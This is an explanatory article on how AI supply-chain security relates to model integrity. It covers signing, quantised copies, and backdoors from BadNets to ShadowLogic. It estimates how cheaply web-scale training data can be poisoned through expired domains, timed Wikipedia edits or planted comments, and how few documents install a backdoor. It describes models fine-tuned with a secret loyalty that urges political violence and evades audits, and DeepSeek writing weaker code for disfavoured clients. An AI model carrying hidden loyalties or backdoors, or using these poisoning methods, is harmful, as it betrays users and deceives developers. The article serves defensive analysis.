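# How AI supply-chain security and model integrity depend on each other

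## What an AI supply chain contains

An AI supply chain consists of the data, software, models, services and infrastructure used to build an AI system, together with the organisations that supply them. Each supplied part, such as a dataset, base model or software package, is called a component. A supplier is upstream of the people who use its component, who are downstream of it. The aim of supply-chain security is to ensure that each component comes from its named supplier and that nobody tampered with it on the way. Model integrity concerns whether the finished model's behaviour contains anything that somebody put there secretly or without authority. The two are connected because a model's behaviour comes from its components, so a fault in a dataset or training script can appear months later as a fault in what the model does.

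Few organisations make every component themselves. Developers rely heavily on public datasets and other people's pre-trained models, and no single organisation can practically vet them all, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models.

### How developers make a language model

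A language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step.

An AI supply chain begins with data. Developers crawl the web, license collections and buy datasets, then filter the text and remove duplicates. A tokenizer splits the text into numbered fragments called tokens. Developers also decide how much of each source to use in training. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the example of a mixture of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. Anyone who could change these proportions could change the model without altering any documents.

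In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in passages of text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. This is the most expensive stage. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that only a few organisations carry it out. Everyone else starts from the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that those organisations release.

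Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. People write some of these answers and other models generate the rest. Annotators then compare answers to the same request, and preference training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict the annotators' choices and then uses its scores as a reward. Another, direct preference optimisation, does not use this second model.

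Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, a test suite scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The tasks, the grading code and the environment where the attempts run are therefore supply-chain components too. If the grading code mistakenly gives a bad attempt a high score, training makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts.

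To package a trained model for others to use, the developer saves the weights in a format such as safetensors or GGUF and adds the tokenizer, a configuration file and usually a chat template, a short script that arranges instructions and messages in the layout used in training. Other people then make derived models by quantising the original (storing its weights with fewer bits so that it is smaller and cheaper to run), merging it with another model, or distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate its outputs).

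At deployment, serving software loads the package, and the operator connects it to prompts, documents, filters and external tools. Operators often collect logs and user ratings from the running system and use them in the next round of training.

A different team typically handles each stage, and the model is kept in separate storage between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI treats that storage as part of the supply chain because an insider with write access could alter the weights there and affect many downstream applications.

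### Five layers and their suppliers

The Coalition divides the AI supply chain into data, model, application and infrastructure. Cesarano and Monperrus divide it into data acquisition, training, inference and a shared software substrate. Neither scheme has a separate category for the conversion and repackaging that happen between a model's release and its use. An analysis of model integrity should treat that work as its own layer, because outsiders do so much of it.

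| Layer | What it contains | Typical suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Web text, licensed collections, example answers, preference rankings, graded tasks | Authors of web pages, crawl operators such as Common Crawl, annotation firms, dataset sellers |
| Software and infrastructure | Training frameworks, libraries, container images, GPU drivers, computing clusters | The maintainers of PyTorch and other open-source projects, Nvidia, cloud providers |
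| Weights | Base models, fine-tuned models, adapters | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Meta (Llama), Google, independent fine-tuners |
| Packaging and transformation | Quantised and merged copies, file formats, tokenizers, chat templates | Community accounts such as Unsloth, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face |
| Deployed application | Prompts, retrieved documents, tools, filters, serving configuration | The deploying firm, makers of frameworks such as LangChain, providers of external services |

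The software layer is larger than most users would guess. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A single firm may not run all 48 projects, so these totals indicate scale, not the size of a typical installation.

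Faults can spread from one layer to the next without an attacker. In late 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other generators are derived from Stable Diffusion, and according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list them all.

### Why nobody can read a model as one reads code

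Suppose a bank's payment program refuses any transfer above £10,000 without a second approval. A reviewer can find the line of code that enforces this rule, and can also find a line that a dishonest programmer has added to exempt one account.

A neural network has no such lines. In the simplest kind, each layer of the network computes

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} is the list of numbers that arrives from the previous layer, w_i and b_i are learned weights, and φ is a simple fixed function. Language models use more elaborate layers, but the ingredients are the same. Developers write the formula, and training supplies the numbers. If a model had learned the bank's rule along with the secret exemption, both would be spread across weights that also serve thousands of unrelated purposes, and the formula would look exactly as it did before.

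Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. They add that a well-arranged software build produces an identical file each time from the same source code and tools, whereas two runs of the same large training procedure produce different weights, because the order of operations on the chips varies and rounding errors accumulate. A customer therefore cannot verify a model simply by retraining it and comparing the files.

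Analysing a model's weights can be useful even if nobody can read them. Reese and colleagues report some success in finding hidden behaviours from statistical anomalies, mainly in smaller models and where the analysts had reference models for comparison.

### BadNets and the first model supply chain

The idea that a trained model could itself be the dangerous component dates from 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who either pays someone else to train an image classifier or downloads one trained by a stranger. The user accepts the model only if it reaches a target accuracy on a private set of test images. The attacker must meet that target and still make the model fail on images the attacker chooses.

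They used *data poisoning*, which means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the trained model does. From a set of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, they copied some pictures, added a small yellow square to each stop sign in the copies and relabelled it as a speed-limit sign. A network trained on the originals and the altered copies had a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. That condition is called the *trigger*, and here it was the yellow square.

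Poisoning and backdoors often go together, but either can occur alone. A saboteur may poison data to make a model worse at everything, with no trigger. An attacker who controls the training can create a backdoor by setting weights by hand, without adding any data.

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered tests in which the implanted behaviour appears. With one attempt per image, it was 90.3% for the yellow square, 94.2% for a bomb sticker and 93.7% for a flower sticker. The number of attempts matters more for language models, whose output is usually partly random. A behaviour that appears in 10% of single attempts has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent attempts, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

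On ordinary pictures the yellow-square network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so it would have passed the user's test. But an average can hide a larger drop in one class. In the bomb version, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might have investigated. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

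Their last experiment tested whether a backdoor would survive when a second user retrained the model. The user took a backdoored network trained on US signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network retrained from a US model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the attackers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before releasing the US model, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary signs. The retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, which was common practice at the time but made it easier for the backdoor to survive.

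The researchers then looked at how people obtained models. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, was a wiki page that listed 39 of them. For some, the page gave a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes completely if one bit changes. Users can compute the hash of the file they download and compare it with the published one. Twenty-two of the linked descriptions had no hash. One model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments beneath it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that the model's author had replaced the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a file replaced by an attacker would have caused the same mismatch.

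They called this whole route from trainer to user the "model supply chain", by analogy with physical goods, and recommended that repositories require digital signatures. A *digital signature* is a value that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into a download server can replace both a model and the hash printed beside it, but cannot sign the replacement without the secret key. Checking a hash or a signature compares a file with what its source published. Neither check covers changes made before publication, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns in guidance issued with seven partner agencies, so an authentic file is not necessarily a trustworthy model.

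### Public model hosting today

Model sharing has since moved to Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish models and datasets. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, uses Hugging Face downloads as the primary measure of adoption. The platform's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) reports that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August, and datasets from 711,000 to one million.

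Most of these are derived from other models. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, the platform counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models alone, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. It also ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives.

Such copies can attract more users than the originals. In the October listing, DeepSeek's own repository for one version of its V4.1 Flash model had 117,000 downloads, while a compressed copy from the research laboratory ISTA-DASLab had 1.38 million. Download counts are a rough measure, since one user may download a file many times, but a gap this large suggests that many people run weights the original developer never handled.

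The platform that hosts a model is also a supplier, and its ownership can change. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. One company would then provide both the main distribution platform for open models and the drivers for many of the chips that run them.

### One firm and everyone it trusts

Suppose a software firm wants a coding agent, a system that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands for a developer. It chooses an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download. The model has 27 billion weights, which would take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is too much for the firm's machines, so it downloads a 4-bit copy of about 14 gigabytes from a community account. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so whoever made the copy has rounded nearly every weight in the original.

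The firm then adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make the model better at programming without changing the base model. An adapter needs the exact base model its maker trained it on, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that its behaviour on any other version is undefined. If the maker used the 16-bit original, the firm is running a combination that neither supplier may have tested. Finally, the firm buys a dataset of programming exercises, trains the adapter further on it and gives the finished agent access to its repositories.

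By that point it has trusted:

- the developer of the base model, and behind it the authors of the web pages, the annotators and the builders of graded tasks that shaped the weights;
- the account that made the 4-bit copy, and the programmers who wrote the quantisation tool;
- the maker of the adapter, and whoever supplied the data for it;
- the seller of the dataset, with its contractors and any model that generated some of the exercises;
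- the hosting platform, and the security of every account from which the firm downloaded something;
- the maintainers of the training and serving software and of the thousands of packages beneath it, the supplier of the GPU drivers and the cloud provider;
- the providers of the agent's tools, and the authors of the documentation and outside code that the agent reads as it works;
- its own employees who can change the prompts, the training scripts or the stored weights.

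The firm has contracts with the dataset seller, the cloud provider and its own staff. It has at best a licence text from most of the others, and there are many it could not name.

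## An authentic file and a trustworthy model

If every supplier on that list signed its files and the firm checked every signature, the firm would know that each component had arrived as its supplier released it, but not whether the coding agent writes weaker code for certain customers.

A file has *artifact integrity* when it is identical to the one its named publisher released. Artifact integrity is all or nothing, since changing a single bit removes it. A claim of artifact integrity is incomplete unless it names the publisher and the specific set of files it covers.

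A model has *behavioural integrity* when nobody has secretly or illegitimately put any of its behaviour there. This depends on how the behaviour arose as well as what it is. A model that gives poor medical advice because its developer had little medical text to train on is a bad model, but the poor advice doesn't violate its integrity. It would if a competitor had planted the same advice in the training data.

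Neither property implies the other, so there are four combinations:

| | Nothing planted in the behaviour | Something planted in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| File as published | An honestly trained model, downloaded intact from its developer | A model whose developer trained it on poisoned data and then signed it |
| File altered since publication | A faithful conversion of the weights to another file format | A copy with a hidden trigger added to its computation graph |

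No check on the file can distinguish the two models in the top row, because both pass. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured what happens when corruption comes before the signature. In its experiments, one AI agent listed a task's requirements, signed the list and passed it to other agents. An attacker inserted a line into the material the first agent read. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, the share of unsafe results rose from 11.1% to 63.9%, and in all 23 unsafe cases the list was already corrupt when the agent signed it. The agent signed requirements rather than model weights, but the order of events is the same when a developer signs a model after training it on poisoned data.

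A file can be altered without malice. Converting a developer's weights to another format changes the bytes, so the developer's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) studied quantised copies made by third parties. For one repository, the researchers repeated the first conversion step from the developer's weights and got a 16-bit file identical to the third party's, so nobody had tampered with it at that step. But a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and sign the result with its own key, and the signature would verify. Such a copy is an authentic release from the converter but an altered version of the developer's model, so users need to know who published it.

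Which files a signature covers matters for a similar reason. A model's computation graph is the list of operations that combine its weights with the user's input. *ShadowLogic* (2025) showed that small changes to this graph can add a backdoor to a language model without altering its weights. A user who compared only the weights with the developer's would find no difference. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the same problem with chat templates and metadata, which people often change after signing because they consider them adjustable settings. The attack in that paper fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user verifies all of it when running the model. NVIDIA's signatures for the models it hosts cover configuration files and tokenizers as well as weights.

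### Sabotage and subversion

Computer security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing corruption) and availability (keeping systems running). In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say that AI systems have integrity if they are "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their behavior". They think integrity gets less attention than the other two aims. An outage loses revenue at once, and the research institute RAND has already studied the theft of model weights in detail, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no comparable framework for integrity.

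The report divides attacks into *model sabotage* and *model subversion*. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own, or more expensive to run. According to the report, developers will probably notice most sabotage in performance tests. Banerjee was more cautious in an earlier essay, noting that an attack could damage real work without lowering benchmark scores. He gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

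Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. They worry least about *systematic ideological bias*, such as a consistent slant towards one government, because it appears across many topics and evaluators can find it by asking repeated questions, although agreeing on what counts as neutral is harder.

A *basic backdoor* stays dormant until its trigger appears, which makes it harder to find. Banerjee suspects that testers would still discover one that fired in every American code base, and that one triggered only by an obscure phrase would be safer for the attacker but would affect only code containing that phrase.

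Banerjee and Aarne consider the *secret loyalty*, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation (the principal), the most dangerous form of tampering in the long run. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. A model with a fully developed secret loyalty would instead look for opportunities itself and choose its own means. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference to the model's capability, since the same poisoned data might produce a simple bias in a weak model and a scheming agent in a strong one. When they wrote their report, they judged that models could not yet scheme for a principal in this way, but expected that they might be able to in the near future.

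Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version of this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuning three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. They trained the models to encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the act would help that politician. Many of the 60,237 training conversations showed the model refusing because the user had expressed no such views or a different politician would benefit, which taught it not to encourage extreme acts in those cases.

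At each size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition and at most 1% of those about another politician. Another language model scored the conversations and agreed with human labels in 45 of the 50 that were checked. All five errors were false alarms, so the true activation rate may be somewhat lower. A conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger was easier to install than the loyalty, reaching nearly 100% activation after fewer than 1,000 training samples.

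### Who may authorise a change

To apply either definition of integrity to a real model, you need to know who was entitled to change it and what it was supposed to do, and you can't get either fact from the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers log who approved each deployment and how they intended the model to behave. Those logs would supply both facts for models that stay with their developer, though some cases would still be hard to judge.

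An honest developer may not know that its training data are poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Anyone may post in a public repository, and DeepSeek chose to use the data, so each party had some authority for what it did. But DeepSeek never approved the resulting behaviour, which defeated the safeguards it had trained into the model. Authority over data is therefore not enough to ensure behavioural integrity, and the model lacks it even though every downloaded copy is authentic.

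In an earlier essay, Banerjee describes a different case involving Pliny. He writes that the training data for xAI's Grok 4 contained so many of Pliny's posts from the social network X that a short reference to Pliny could switch off the model's safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and adds that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. If Banerjee is right, this was accidental contamination rather than an attack, though the model still departed from its developer's specification.

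A developer can also hide a behaviour on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent for abuse by people in charge. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. The software was genuine and Volkswagen had authorised it, but regulators judged the cars by emissions law, not by the company's specification. An AI model with a concealed preference for its developer's chief executive could likewise be genuine and authorised. Banerjee and Aarne would still count it as an integrity violation because they wrote "secret *or* unauthorized". If they had written "and", a developer could avoid a violation by authorising the hidden behaviour itself.

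Other writers differ on who must be unaware of a loyalty for it to count as secret. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* defines a secret loyalty as one concealed from other legitimate actors, "including the AI developer". Read strictly, this definition excludes a loyalty that the whole company knew about. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, instead makes secrecy depend on whether operators, auditors and users know. It names AI company executives as possible principals, and treats a loyalty written into a published specification as overt. This test is better for customers, who suffer the same harm whether or not the developer's management knew about the loyalty.

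Developers keep most details of their training confidential for ordinary commercial reasons, so secrecy alone is too broad a test. *AI loyalty* (2020), an ethics paper, suggests a way to narrow it. It considers a system loyal if the designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and put users' interests first. An undisclosed preference for the developer's own products creates a conflict with an honest user, whereas an undisclosed rule against helping counterfeiters does not. There will be disputes over cases in between, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that human organisations already blur the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty".

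An accidental flaw can look just like a backdoor. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, running each one five times with each of 121 combinations of irrelevant phrases about the supposed client. Without any added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The Tibet example was picked from 121 combinations, so it probably overstates the typical effect, and an automated judge with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 scored the answers. Still, CrowdStrike found statistically significant differences for several phrases, including references to Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

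CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese political rules also taught the model negative associations with these names, which then affected its code. If so, the insecure code breaks any reasonable specification, but nobody put it there deliberately. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of malicious attacks on AI agents, excludes ordinary model errors from its count for a similar reason. The customer in Tibet gets the weak code either way, but the remedy depends on whether someone intended it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the threat of punishment can deter an attacker but has no effect on an accident of training. It also warns that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be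 easier to explain away.

The same model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after it had planned a full answer. A deliberate policy is more plausible here, because Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The law is public, and a Chinese regulator might say that the model meets its specification, but a foreign customer who bought a programming assistant would judge it by a different specification.

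A customer can change a model too. Suppose a security firm fine-tunes a downloaded model until it no longer refuses to write attack code, and uses it to test the firm's own network. The model has lost its safety training and may well be more dangerous. But if the licence allows the change and the firm makes it openly, behavioural integrity is intact, because the firm was entitled to decide and the model does what the firm specified. If an engineer made the same change without approval, it would be unauthorised. If the firm sold the modified model as the original, the change would be hidden from the buyers. The weights could be identical in all three cases. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuned weights need a new signature and that each party should vouch separately for its own contribution, which would at least show buyers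 where the developer's work ended.

A developer and its customer may also disagree about who has the final say over a model's behavior. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. It argued in court that Anthropic might "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" during a war if it felt that the military was crossing the company's red lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied that it cannot control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government was still defending the designation on 19 May, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. The kind of update the Pentagon feared would have a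 valid signature and the developer's approval, but the customer would regard it as sabotage.

### From a valid signature to trust

People who promote model signing often describe it in terms of trust. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents it as a foundation of trust for machine learning, and NVIDIA speaks of a "verifiable chain of trust from development to deployment". Their technical claims are more modest, and concern where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. A customer could nevertheless take such phrases as an argument for trusting the model itself, which would run as follows:

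1. The publisher's signature verifies on every file that affects the model's behaviour.
2. Only the publisher could have made that signature.
3. Therefore nobody has altered the model since the publisher signed it.
4. The publisher knows what the model will do.
5. The publisher would not sign a model that does something harmful and undisclosed.
6. Therefore the model will not do anything harmful and undisclosed.

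A publisher can make the first premise true by signing templates and configuration files as well as weights. The second holds as long as nobody else obtains the secret key. Together they support the third, which is artifact integrity. The fifth is a judgement about character, and a dishonest converter or a disloyal executive would make it false.

The fourth fails even when everyone is honest, because a publisher cannot read its model's weights as it would read source code. Google (2023) wrote on its security blog that inspecting a model is not enough to tell whether somebody has injected bad behaviour into it.

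Lamerton and Roger's audits show how little ordinary questioning may reveal. They tried five techniques, including asking directly and starting an answer for the model to complete, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model. They found no sign of the loyalty in any response unless the auditor already knew which politician it favoured. Telling the auditor what kind of conversation would activate it made no difference. When the auditor knew the politician, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of responses. Without the name, an automated auditing agent that held longer conversations also could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals.

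These auditors could only talk to the model, but a publisher usually has more information. In the same study, a language model that read samples of the training data identified poisoned conversations even when they were a small share of the mixture, though less precisely as that share fell. A developer that controls all its data and reads it carefully is therefore better placed to know its model than an outsider. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's base model can't see the earlier training data, but it can sign the result just as easily.

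What the publisher knows about a model can also be lost as the model passes between teams. According to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that develops a model-signing standard, nothing on a public hub indicates that an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended. Publishers often make claims about their data, code and security scans, but a valid signature on the weights does not show that these claims are true. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) finds that the claims are rarely cryptographically bound to the files they describe.

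People who build verification tools mostly accept these limits. *Sentry* (2025) describes a signature as a way to verify that nobody has tampered with a file in transit. *Modelstamp* (2026) lists poisoned training data, backdoored weights and adversarial behaviour among the things its tool does not detect.

Their best reply is that no one should expect so much of a signature, and that the third step is valuable without the sixth. Banerjee and Aarne particularly worry about *model swaps*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the genuine one. Even careful checks of the training data would not reveal the swap, but comparing the model with signed records would. *Signed but Not Safe* supports the same point. When the attacker tampered with a signed list in transit between agents, none of the model families produced an unsafe result.

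Signatures also help establish who is responsible for a model. A publisher that has signed one cannot easily claim later that somebody else made the file, and a publisher with a reputation and assets to lose has a reason to check for poisoning before signing. The signature supports the claim that the publisher will answer for what the model does, which is weaker than the claim that the publisher knows what it will do. Even the weaker claim depends on who the publisher is, since a valid signature from a pseudonymous account can leave a customer with nobody to hold responsible.

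## How poisoned data enters a training set, and how much is needed

A publisher that signs a model can vouch for its training data only as far as it knows what that data contains, and it knows least about the web text used in pretraining. To poison a model through that text, an attacker has to get enough planted passages into the training set to change the model's behaviour. Most early research studied the effects of poisoned data and assumed that the attacker could insert it.

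### Expired addresses and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways an outsider could actually do this and found two.

One attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. They are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Anyone who trains a model on such a list downloads the pictures later, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them controls the pictures at those addresses, though not the captions. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. Older datasets were cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired.

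An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but developers train on periodic snapshots. The snapshot program visits articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach an article and edit that article just beforehand. The snapshot then keeps the false version even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page.

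Wikipedia could defend itself by taking snapshots in random order, or by waiting for trusted moderators' corrections before it includes an edit. For the image lists, Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a hash of each picture, which applies artifact integrity checks to data. Six of the ten datasets now have such checks. However, a hash check rejects pictures that their hosts have only resized, and it can't detect poison that was already there when the maintainer indexed the picture.

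Both methods require the attacker to know which pages a dataset will contain. Most pretraining text comes from broad crawls of ordinary websites, and an outsider cannot be sure which of those pages a dataset will include.

### From a comment box to a training corpus

An attacker could instead post comments under large numbers of other people's web pages and hope that some end up in a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

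P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.

To avoid harming real sites, the researchers tested the next two steps on saved pages, where they replaced existing comments with questions and answers of about 37 words. They then ran a standard tool that extracts a page's main text and discards menus and other clutter. The tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

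The last step applied the filters used to prepare Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% survived all three. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends largely on the article above it. This may be why the researchers gained little by having a language model reword planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters.

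The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must try n/0.0013 pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in its experiments. Getting that many into the corpus would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages. Nearly all of these have no comment box, so the attacker would post only about 6,400 comments, which automated spam could easily do.

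The true number of pages is probably higher. A page that displays comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those and everything else stayed the same, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of pages would rise to around 820,000. Many sites also run spam filters that can't be detected from a saved page. The estimate is also based on one set of corpus filters, and commercial developers may use others. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to one million pages.

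Open corpora would be easier to poison because their developers publish the sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can choose suitable pages and test text in advance. Poisoning would also be easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data.

Graf and colleagues compare their figure of 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%. The comparison is a little misleading, since an attacker would have to try to poison every page in the crawl to succeed on 0.13% of them.

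Advertisements turned out to be useless for inserting poisoned text, although anyone can buy them and they appear on many sites. Advertising networks usually fill their slots when a visitor's browser runs a page's scripts, but Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Of more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. The researchers then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that did run scripts. Most of the advertisements loaded in separate frames that the crawler could not read, and no advertiser's wording reached the extracted text.

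Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, rewrote each page with GPT-4o-mini and checked what poison remained.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Share of documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
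| A harmful answer to a question with a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
| The same | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore defends well against strange strings but poorly against fluent falsehoods. This difference also weakens the estimate of 190,000 pages, which combines an inclusion rate for fluent comments with a threshold that Souly's team measured using gibberish. If a developer rewrote its whole corpus, an attacker would have to try more than 15 million pages to get 250 gibberish documents through. The documents in the Souly experiment were also much longer than a comment, averaging 1,680 tokens.

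Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments would affect a model by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights) on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning later removed most of the difference.

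The model read about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% of its training data is some 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering tests. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to post on nearly eight million pages to get that many included. The smallest model read only about 2.6 billion tokens, so the same percentage came to roughly 500 comments, and its preference for the attacker's choice still rose from 55.3% to 58.3%. The researchers did not test so few comments on the larger models, or fewer on any model, so their results do not show that 250 comments could shift a model's opinions.

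### Why the count can matter more than the share

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. They typically assumed 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text and would make big models seem fairly safe.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the *perplexity* of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is.

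With 250 poisoned documents, the average increase across 300 test prompts and three training runs exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, but the effect was about the same.

The result is less strange given how little clean data does to counteract a trigger. On a recipe website, a thousand true claims about salt compete with one false claim. But hardly any clean document contains an artificial trigger, so another hundred billion clean tokens provide almost no examples of what else should follow it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of separate weight updates involving poison may matter too. When they packed many poisoned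 samples into the same batch, the attack required more of them.

The pattern held for other behaviours. The researchers took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen rather than on their share, which varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

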